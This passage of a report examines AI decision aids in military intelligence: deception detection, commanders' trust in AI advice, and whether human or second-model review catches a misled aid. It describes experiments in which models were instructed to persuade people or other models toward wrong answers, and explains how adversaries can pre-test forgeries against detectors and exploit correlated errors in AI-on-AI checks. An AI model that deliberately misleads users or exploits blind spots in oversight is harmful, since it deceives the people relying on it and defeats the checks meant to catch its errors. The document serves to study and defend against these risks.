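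Even a detector with 74.4 per cent accuracy would be awkward to use. If 50 of 1,000 informants' reports were lies, and the detector were equally accurate on lies and truths, it would flag 37 of the lies and 243 true reports, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

In much military deception, the person making the report is not lying. A patrol that mistakes six inflatable tanks for real ones will honestly report six tanks, and no analysis of the report's wording will reveal the deception.

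Forged images can contain traces such as inconsistent shadows or patterns characteristic of the software that made them, but these traces change as the software does. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available image detectors scored 45 per cent lower than on older tests, on a standard measure of how well they separate real images from fake ones. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. Forgery detectors also cannot expose a decoy in a genuine photograph, because the photograph itself is not forged.

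### Suspecting a motive

An aid has to consider that somebody may have a hostile motive before it can infer what an opponent wants others to believe. Language models seem less likely than people to do this unprompted. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and either reports them or keeps quiet. When people explained the employee's behaviour in their own words, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, did so at most 1 per cent of the time. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent.

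In a similar test with rating scales, four recent Claude models also rated hostile motives lower than people did. Wu and Shi also measured Gemma's internal activity to check whether the model detected malice but left it out of its answers. They found little sign of malice there either. So asking such a model to be frank may not help much, but it might help a lot to tell it what each source stands to gain.

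The human readers may have been too cynical, so their opinions can't be treated as the truth. An aid should also have no trouble taking a declared enemy's obvious motive into account. The weakness matters more with sources whose loyalty nobody has questioned, such as a local engineer who reports that the bridge has collapsed.

A model may recognise bad advice and still follow it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models 24 tasks, such as picking the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choosing the one code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, which knew the right answer, acted as an adviser and in some runs had instructions to steer the first model away from that answer. The average success rate was about 71 per cent without advice and 31 per cent with hostile advice.

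Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the models to score each suggestion before acting, the models generally rated harmful ones below zero and helpful ones above it, but often did not act on these scores. The researchers recovered roughly the original performance by adding a separate step that used the scores to decide whether to follow the adviser. A model's skill at the tasks did not predict how well it resisted harmful suggestions. The study had only 24 tasks and no human comparison, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the drop in performance is too large to dismiss.

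### Checking the whole picture

Software is better suited to checking whether reports are consistent, because much of the work is arithmetic. If one report puts a tank company at the bridge at 02:00 and another puts the same company 60 kilometres away at 02:30, the tanks would have had to drive at 120 kilometres an hour, so at least one report is wrong. A program can search thousands of reports for such contradictions.

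Reports can also agree too closely. Suppose genuine measurements of the distance to a vehicle scatter around the true distance with a standard deviation of 50 metres. If ten supposedly independent measurements have a standard deviation of 10 metres or less, the staff should ask why, since such close agreement would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The explanation may be innocent, for instance that one measurement reached the aid ten times, but the staff would still have fewer than ten independent measurements.

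Independent sensors give an aid more to compare, but averaging their readings can hide disagreement. Suppose a camera and a radar both detect tanks, but a thermal camera shows objects no warmer than the ground. A majority vote would favour tanks by two to one. A better method is to look for explanations that fit all three readings, in this case either decoys or tanks whose engines have been off all night, and to check again when crews would normally start the engines.

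People often neglect evidence that ought to exist but does not, like the experts in the study Heuer describes, who overlooked the gaps in an incomplete diagram. An aid can start from a list of what a tank company normally leaves behind, such as tracks, fuel deliveries and engine heat, and check for each. Suppose the tanks are equally likely to be real or fake. On soft ground, a drone would find tracks 80 per cent of the time if they were real and 10 per cent of the time if they were fake. If it finds none, the chance that they are real falls to:

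(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18 per cent

On hard ground, where the drone would find the tracks of real tanks 20 per cent of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to 47 per cent. The aid therefore has to take into account how likely the search was to find any tracks that were there. If the drone never flew over the approach road, a report of no tracks is almost no evidence about whether the tanks are real.

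### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer also developed a method for organising such evidence, called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour, and then asks whether the conclusion would still hold if a key piece of evidence turned out to be false.

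| Evidence at the bridge | Real tanks | Decoys | Tanks have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shows six tank shapes | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Radio traffic comes from the bank | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Drone finds no tracks on soft ground | Against | Fits | Against |
| No fuel trucks for two days | Against | Fits | Fits |

Real tanks would produce the camera images and radio traffic, but so would decoys with a transmitter. The tracks and fuel trucks are more useful because they distinguish real tanks from decoys.

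A vague suspicion of deception fits almost any evidence, so this method can favour it unfairly. The staff need to make the suspicion specific enough that evidence could disprove it. For example, if the enemy put out inflatable tanks last night, the tanks should stay cold at dawn and should not move. Counting marks also ignores how likely each explanation was to begin with, which Bayes' rule would take into account.

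Trials with analysts have given mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced people's tendency to favour their first idea, but only among participants without professional experience in intelligence analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate.

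A simple statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. An aid could do this instantly. It could also update the table of hypotheses as reports arrive, but a person or a model would still have to judge every cell. A language model that does not account for a hostile motive may leave out the decoy column.

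### When the deceiver can run the test first

Publishing a good detector, or letting the enemy capture one, can make the enemy's deception more effective. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of forged pictures. An enemy with a copy makes 1,000 forgeries, runs them all through it and sends only the ten that pass. The detector will miss all ten, even though it still catches 99 per cent of forgeries that haven't been screened this way.

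The attackers in the Go experiments had this kind of access. They could not see KataGo's internal settings, but they could give it any position and see how it responded. Plans have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation with 50 invented scenarios, in which friendly plans won 92 per cent of the time against a single enemy response and 82 per cent when the enemy chose the best of eight. The scoring was artificial, but an aid that tests a plan against only one possible deception will probably overrate it for the same reason.

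An army can keep its detectors secret, vary them and hold some back for important decisions. Secrecy is harder to maintain if the aid relies on a commercial model that the enemy can also rent, or if the enemy can see which decoys draw fire.

The most durable checks are those that still take substantial resources to defeat once the enemy knows about them. An inflatable tank is cheap, but an enemy that knows the aid also checks for tracks, heat and fuel trucks must supply all three, which takes vehicles, fuel and soldiers away from the real defence. That may be too much to divert for a deception about a minor bridge, but not for one about an invasion. In 1944 the Allies planned real bombing raids around an attack they never meant to make.

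## Do commanders trust AI advice too much or too little?

Whether an AI aid recognises the inflatable tanks at the bridge or mistakes them for real ones matters only if the commander believes it. Lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI worry mostly that commanders will trust it too much. They often assume that automation bias will make human approval a mere formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they frequently say this without evidence, and that repetition may turn it into conventional wisdom.

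Since 2023, researchers have run a few experiments with cadets, soldiers and senior officers. Most found that people deferred to AI less than predicted by the theory that commanders rubber-stamp its advice. In real operations, both too much trust and too little have led to disasters.

### Friend or enemy at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 West Point cadets, who are training to become US Army officers. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an adviser then gave its own answer, and the cadet could keep or change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst. Its answers were right or wrong at random.

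The comparison group was 702 civilians from nine countries who took the same test in 2022. Like the cadets, they were in their late teens or twenties and had attended university. The counts below cover only the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
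| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the AI, as a share of wrong-advice trials only (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the counted trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the civilians more than one time in six. The cadets' rate was still less than half the civilians', and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

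Much of the 45 per cent that Kahn and colleagues call "algorithm aversion" may not be aversion. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets did five easy trials each, or 1,180 in total, and by design an AI gave advice in four out of nine of these, or about 524. The published count is 516, so it seems to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer was counted as averse to algorithms.

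By a rough estimate, the cadets rejected about half of the AI advice that would have corrected a wrong answer. This assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice. Of the 258 trials in which the AI was right, the cadets would then have needed correcting in about 59, and they switched in only 29. The same method gives a rejection rate of about 80 per cent for the civilians. The estimates are sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If time pressure cut the cadets' accuracy to 65 per cent, they rejected about two-thirds of the corrections. Still, both groups probably rejected a good deal of right advice, and the cadets may have done better than the civilians despite the similar published percentages.

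Even refusing the AI's advice isn't clear evidence of distrust. As Kahn and colleagues point out, participants may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without having any opinion of the AI. The adviser was also right only half the time on questions with two possible answers, so its advice was no better than a guess and ignoring it did no harm on average. Participants did not know this. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", which was reasonable given that they had no other information about it. But the adviser described this way was no more accurate than the other one, so the experiment cannot show whether participants' trust matched the aid's actual reliability.

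The cadets' better resistance to wrong advice also has several possible causes. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but say they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The civilians scored 52 per cent during practice, hardly better than guessing, so some may not have been trying very hard. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the two groups took the test three years apart, with ChatGPT released in between. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

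The 2022 test, which two of the three researchers ran with about 9,000 adults, had suggested that a little knowledge is risky. People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers interpreted this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better-calibrated trust among the well-informed. This is plausible, but the test counted a switch towards a right answer the same as a switch towards a wrong one. The results therefore show how readily each group changed their minds, but a commander also needs to know whether those changes made the answers more accurate.

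### Approving strikes and pulling triggers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, is a much larger study and closer to real targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI aid that a military uses to select targets, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes. Some participants received intelligence from the AI aid, and others from human intelligence officers.

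Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans than from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that this gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, is a little more cautious. According to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion to AI and made people evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

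This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they scrutinise its targets enough. If, to use invented figures, officers approved 95 per cent of the strikes proposed by human analysts and 85 per cent of those proposed by an AI, they would show a clear aversion to AI but still approve most of its targets. "Aversion" here means preferring a human source, whereas at West Point it meant keeping one's answer when the AI was right. Rejecting more of an AI's strikes is an error only if the rejected targets were sound.

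Approvals depended on more than trust in the source. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in the comments on Schneier's post. An experiment that measures only trust in AI would miss this.

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia tested a faster decision for their paper *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner who protects a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with either a weapon or something harmless such as a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels in the style of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

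Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, although the trainees needed help. In the sharper footage of one scene, the published estimates imply that they made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 30 per cent of the time when he carried a camera. Most of them therefore seem to have shot the man when he carried a camera, and correct labels did little or nothing to prevent this.

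Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and suspect that some responded by ignoring all of them. They also think people prefer what they can see for themselves. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But the result suggests that a general warning may make people discard good advice along with bad, as Heuer feared it would with intelligence analysts.

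### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The services will choose generals and admirals from this group, so these officers are closer to senior command than cadets or trainees are. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer rated nine hypothetical military AI systems with randomly varied features.

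The officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with humans and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

These officers did not express blind faith. But Lushenko measured what they said about a system, not what they did with its advice, and the descriptions included the system's accuracy and the number of people it would kill. A commander deciding whether to accept a recommendation wants to know both but usually can't. Many of the hypothetical systems were also drones and robots rather than aids that advise a staff.

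A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares officers at civilian universities. These students trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed a lot to the mission. This makes it harder to generalise from West Point, because cadets may resist bad advice better than civilians of the same age but still be more trusting than their future commanders.

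In one experiment, advice did sway many people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Sparing every civilian would mean about six million deaths in total, and sparing every soldier about four million.

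After the assistant recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, about half the cadets moved towards that option, whether the assistant was human or robotic. When it then recommended protecting civilians, most of those who had moved changed their answers again, often back to their original choice. Some may have switched only because the researchers asked the same question three times, which the study can't rule out because no group went without advice. Still, a far larger share changed their answers than at West Point. The cadets had worked with the assistant for months and had no guide to the right answer.

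### Patriot, the Vincennes and Gaza

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted this. A British inquiry thought the transmitter that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the system's software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air defence accidents as one of three case studies of over-reliance, alongside Tesla's Autopilot and the automation in Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

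The opposite mistake, trusting the system too little, killed far more people in July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with 290 people on board. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

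That description is a little too simple, because the crew of the Vincennes may never have decided to distrust Aegis. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. They may have misread correct data because it conflicted with their expectations, as the analysts Heuer describes do. If so, a better reputation for Aegis would not have helped, because they already believed that its data supported them.

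Neither Patriot nor Aegis used machine learning, and both crews had to decide within minutes. More recent claims of blind trust concern Gaza. In 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the summary in CIGI's *AI at War*, officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, even though the system reportedly had a 10 per cent error rate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

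The Israeli army replied that the investigation exaggerated the role of these tools, as Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* notes. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* urges caution because so little information is public. In discussing another system, Habsora, it describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who build up a bank of targets before a war, so a quick final approval might follow slower human work. This may not apply to Lavender.

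Outsiders cannot settle how long the approvals took, but the dispute is also about what a fast approval would mean. An officer who believes the system is nearly always right, when it is wrong one time in ten, shows automation bias. If commanders know the error rate and order their staff to accept it, an officer who approves in 20 seconds is following policy, and more scepticism among junior officers would change little. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about procedures that direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

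A headquarters can also trust some of a system's output too much and some too little, so asking how much it trusts "the machine" can be misleading. Before the school strike in Minab, staff believed an outdated target record, while officials reportedly ignored the software's alerts about old intelligence.

These cases don't show how often either error happens. They are known because people died, and public records contain little about crews that were right to overrule or believe their systems.

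### Why the laboratory and the field differ

Time pressure does not explain rubber-stamping very well. Participants at West Point had seven or ten seconds for their first answer, and mostly kept it. The crew of the Vincennes had only minutes and went against their system, while the Patriot crew had about a minute and went along with theirs. Time pressure probably makes people fall back on what they already believe. A unit that has trained to trust its software will then accept the software's answer, while a crew that expects an attack may conclude that it is under attack.

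The number of decisions could matter more than the time available for each one. The US campaign against Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 57 hours, or about seven people working full eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under two hours. War on the Rocks argues that human review turns into "checkbox compliance" as the interval between detecting a target and striking it collapses. No experiment reviewed here asked participants to judge more than 12 cases, so none could have detected this effect.

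Whether people can check the advice for themselves better explains much of the difference. The trainees in Australia could see the stranger, and the cadets at West Point had a guide to the aircraft. In the nine-country test, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures. The cadets in Tossell's experiment had nothing to check against, and half of them moved. Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes a similar result from simulated drone strikes, where people trusted an AI too much under uncertain conditions. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims, and interviews suggested that they took the decisions seriously.

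MeriTalk's *When the Stakes Are High, Will People Trust AI?* reports a result that does not fit this explanation. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that people preferred their own judgement even when an AI gave perfect advice and ignoring it left them worse off. But if the explanation is broadly right, the experiments with the most reassuring results are the least like a headquarters. A brigade commander sees the far bank only as symbols that the aid has put on a map, and the evidence behind those symbols may be several systems away.

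Long experience with a good system could also increase trust more than any of the short experiments can show. Participants at West Point saw ten cases, and got feedback on their answers only in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Some of the extra trust is reasonable. If an aid were wrong 1 per cent of the time, an officer would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing 300 right answers in a row, so after such a run it makes sense to believe that the error rate is lower. But the officer will also have learned from those 300 cases that checking wastes time.

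Fear of blame could make officers trust AI too much or too little. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that commanders who rely on their own expertise and get it wrong may look negligent, while those who follow an AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available. But the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow AI when collateral damage would be high, and those are the strikes most likely to lead to an investigation. Lushenko found weak statistical evidence that officers who wanted Congress to approve the use of AI trusted it slightly more, and suggests that such approval may shield commanders when things go wrong. Experiments don't put anyone's career at risk, so how blame affects real decisions remains mostly guesswork.

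The evidence does not show that commanders generally trust AI too much or too little. People seem to undervalue an aid when they have their own view of the scene and to rely on it when they do not. The evidence for that reliance is thinner, mainly two simulations and a few accidents, but AI aids leave commanders without their own view as they take over more of the steps between the sensor and the commander.

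### When an opponent chooses the errors

None of these military experiments used advice that an opponent had corrupted. At West Point, the wrong answers occurred at random. In Australia, the researchers wrote the wrong labels. The Israeli experiments compared AI with human analysts, and Lushenko's officers rated hypothetical systems. The nearest equivalent is a study by Robinson and colleagues with no human participants, in which a hostile adviser misled language models.

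This gap matters because random errors are easier to catch than errors caused by deception. At West Point, the AI's random errors often contradicted what participants could see. Inflatable tanks can fool both the image-recognition software and the officer who looks at the picture, so the aid's wrong answer confirms the officer's own mistake. The West Point scoring could also have hidden such cases. If the counts include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed, a cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and kept that answer was recorded as correctly rejecting wrong advice.

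An opponent could also exploit an aid's explanations. Detailed information made the Israeli personnel as willing to act on AI as on human intelligence, which is an improvement if the information is sound. At the bridge, an aid might support its claim of six tanks with a photograph, a radio intercept and a patrol's report. The display would look convincing even though the defenders had staged everything it cited.

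An aid's good record can also mislead, as Garbo's did, if an opponent doesn't interfere with the aid until the day of the attack. No experiment has measured how officers respond when a system they have come to trust fails at a moment the enemy chose.

It is also unclear how officers would respond to learning that the enemy is manipulating their aid. They might become more careful about the kinds of report the enemy can influence and keep using the rest. Or they might ignore the aid altogether, as some of the Australian trainees may have done after a mild warning. In that case, the enemy could neutralise a good aid by letting the officers discover one successful deception.

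An experiment could test this with fairly modest resources. Officers would work for some weeks with an aid that is usually right, while a separate team decides when and how to deceive it. A comparison group would use an aid that makes the same number of errors, but at random. The researchers would have to record both how much correct advice each group rejects and how much wrong advice it accepts.

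## Can human review catch an AI aid that has been misled?

Armed forces usually answer worries about AI aids by pointing out that a person approves every decision, which is known as keeping a human in the loop. If the aid mistakes inflatable tanks for real ones, the officer reviewing its recommendation should notice and reject it. In September 2026, however, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

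Human review works as a safeguard only if four conditions hold. The reviewer must have enough time to check the aid's answer, and must have information that the aid lacks. The reviewer must also tend to make mistakes on different cases from the aid, since otherwise the reviewer will approve the aid's wrong answers. Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse approval, in practice as well as under the rules. An opponent who manipulates the aid's inputs can weaken the first three conditions, and pressure within the headquarters can remove the fourth.

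### How many errors a reviewer leaves

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong because the enemy has manipulated its inputs. One reviewer has separate sources, such as a patrol and a drone that the enemy cannot influence. Another sees only what is on the aid's screen. With invented but plausible catch rates, the results are:

| Check | Share of errors caught | Wrong recommendations left |
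|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 (10%) |
| Reviewer with separate sources | 70% | 30 (3%) |
| Reviewer with the same manipulated picture | 10% | 90 (9%) |
| Second AI model on the same feed | perhaps 10% | 90 (9%) |

A human review that catches 70 per cent of the AI aid's errors and one that catches 10 per cent would look identical in official records, because a qualified officer examined every recommendation in both. If the aid makes 100 wrong recommendations, a commander who assumes the higher rate when the lower one is true will expect 30 to get through review, but 90 will.

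Reviewers also reject good advice. If the reviewer with the manipulated picture wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 sound recommendations, the headquarters loses 45 good recommendations to remove 10 bad ones. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong strike would kill civilians and rejecting a sound one would only delay the attack.

### Running out of time

At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 recommendations takes about 167 hours. A headquarters that can spare only 50 hours can check 300 of them. If it picks those at random, they will include about 30 of the 100 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of those errors will find about 21, so about 7.9 per cent of all 1,000 recommendations will still be wrong.

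The staff could do better by concentrating on doubtful cases. But if they use the aid's own confidence to identify these, they may skip the cases in which the deception worked best. Ten minutes is also enough only to reread the evidence the aid cites, and is usually too short for an independent check, such as flying a drone to the bridge and back.

An opponent can deliberately use up the reviewers' time with decoys. The staff spend another ten minutes on each decoy that leads to a recommendation, even if they recognise it as a decoy.

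### When people make the same mistake as the machine

Errors are correlated when two judges tend to make them together because they share data, training or assumptions. Medicine offers good evidence of how much this matters for human review. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Adding up their counts gives 27,221 decisions. The AI was wrong in 6,068 of them:

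| Clinician's first answer | Cases in which the AI was wrong | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,367 | 2,512 (75%) |
| Also wrong | 2,701 | 316 (12%) |

Clinicians who had judged a case correctly usually kept their answer, but those who had got the same case wrong seldom corrected their mistake. One study supplied 245 of the 316 corrections, and without it the correction rate falls from 12 per cent to about 5 per cent.

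Although nobody was trying to deceive these clinicians, their errors overlapped with the AI's. Their first answers were wrong in 45 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong and 17 per cent of those it got right. One likely reason is that some images are hard for everyone. However, five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so their designers had some control over which cases it got wrong.

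Overall, the clinicians corrected 47 per cent of the AI's errors. A successful deception would increase the share of cases in which the reviewer also starts out wrong. If that share rose from 45 to 90 per cent and the two correction rates stayed the same, review would catch 18 per cent of the errors.

Officers in a headquarters may be worse than the clinicians at catching an AI's mistakes, because the clinicians committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's. An officer who opens a map on which the AI has already marked six tanks has no earlier answer to hold to.

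### Asking a second model

A headquarters short of reviewers might have one AI model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

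If each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, both are wrong in 1 per cent + *ρ* × 9 per cent of cases, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. That is 1 per cent if the errors are independent and 10 per cent if the correlation is 1, in which case the second model catches none of the first model's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on simple true or false claims. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, switching to a model from a different family would lower the share of errors that both models miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. In the actual tests, the benefit depended on how the verdicts were read. With one method, pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer false claims than pairs from the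 same family (8.9 against 9.8 per cent), but with another they accepted slightly more (8.9 against 8.4). A model from another family may be less accurate, which can cancel out the gain from its different errors.

Other tests have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so buying the two best models may give a commander less protection than expected.

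Adding many more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote it.

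These models made errors even though no enemy was trying to deceive them. If two of them examine the same staged photograph of six tanks, it could mislead both in the same way, however different their training was.

Staff can expose some shared errors with little effort by asking each model separately whether the tanks are real and whether they are decoys. If a model answers yes to both questions, one answer must be wrong, and the staff can see this without knowing which. But if a model consistently answers that the tanks are real, which is the answer the enemy wants, the test cannot catch the error.

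### Do people and AI do better together?

The case for review also assumes that a person and an AI will judge better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as an officer does when approving or rejecting a target.

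The average conceals an important difference, which two tasks from the same group of researchers illustrate:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds seem to have known when to overrule the AI. Those judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, and their interventions made the AI's results worse. Across all the experiments, when people were better than the AI, adding it improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations over working alone. When the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

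Most of that work predates today's language models, but newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI and again found that it helped people. In the comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. A second AI from a different model family also checked samples, but the researchers acknowledge that it may make similar errors.

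These experiments do not justify removing the human reviewer from armed forces' decisions, because they mostly measured ordinary errors. An AI that judges better than the reviewer in ordinary conditions may judge worse when an enemy deceives it. The reviewer is most useful then, provided that they can judge the disputed case better than the aid, as the bird-watchers could.

### Advice intended to mislead

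A few experiments come closer to deception by giving people an AI adviser that deliberately argues for wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, a language model. They instructed the model to defend a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

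In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. One group's adviser was wrong four times in a row, yet it still persuaded them 61 per cent of the time on the fifth question. They had felt unsure about that question, so about 40 per cent might have switched by chance, but seeing the adviser's earlier mistakes had clearly not stopped it from persuading them.

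Feedback still made a large difference. Across the experiments, people accepted a consistently wrong adviser's answers 21 per cent of the time with feedback and 48 per cent without it. Without feedback, a consistently right adviser was no more persuasive than a consistently wrong one.

A headquarters often resembles the condition without feedback. Suppose the aid recommends a strike on the inflatable tanks, and a missile hits them. A drone films burning objects where the tanks had been, and the aid records six tanks destroyed. This false feedback makes the aid look more reliable to the staff than before.

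The students in the first experiment could tell that the bad adviser was often wrong, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the possibility that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 and the possibility that it had instructions to mislead them at 5.9. Officers need to know the difference, because an enemy can time an aid's failures to do the most harm.

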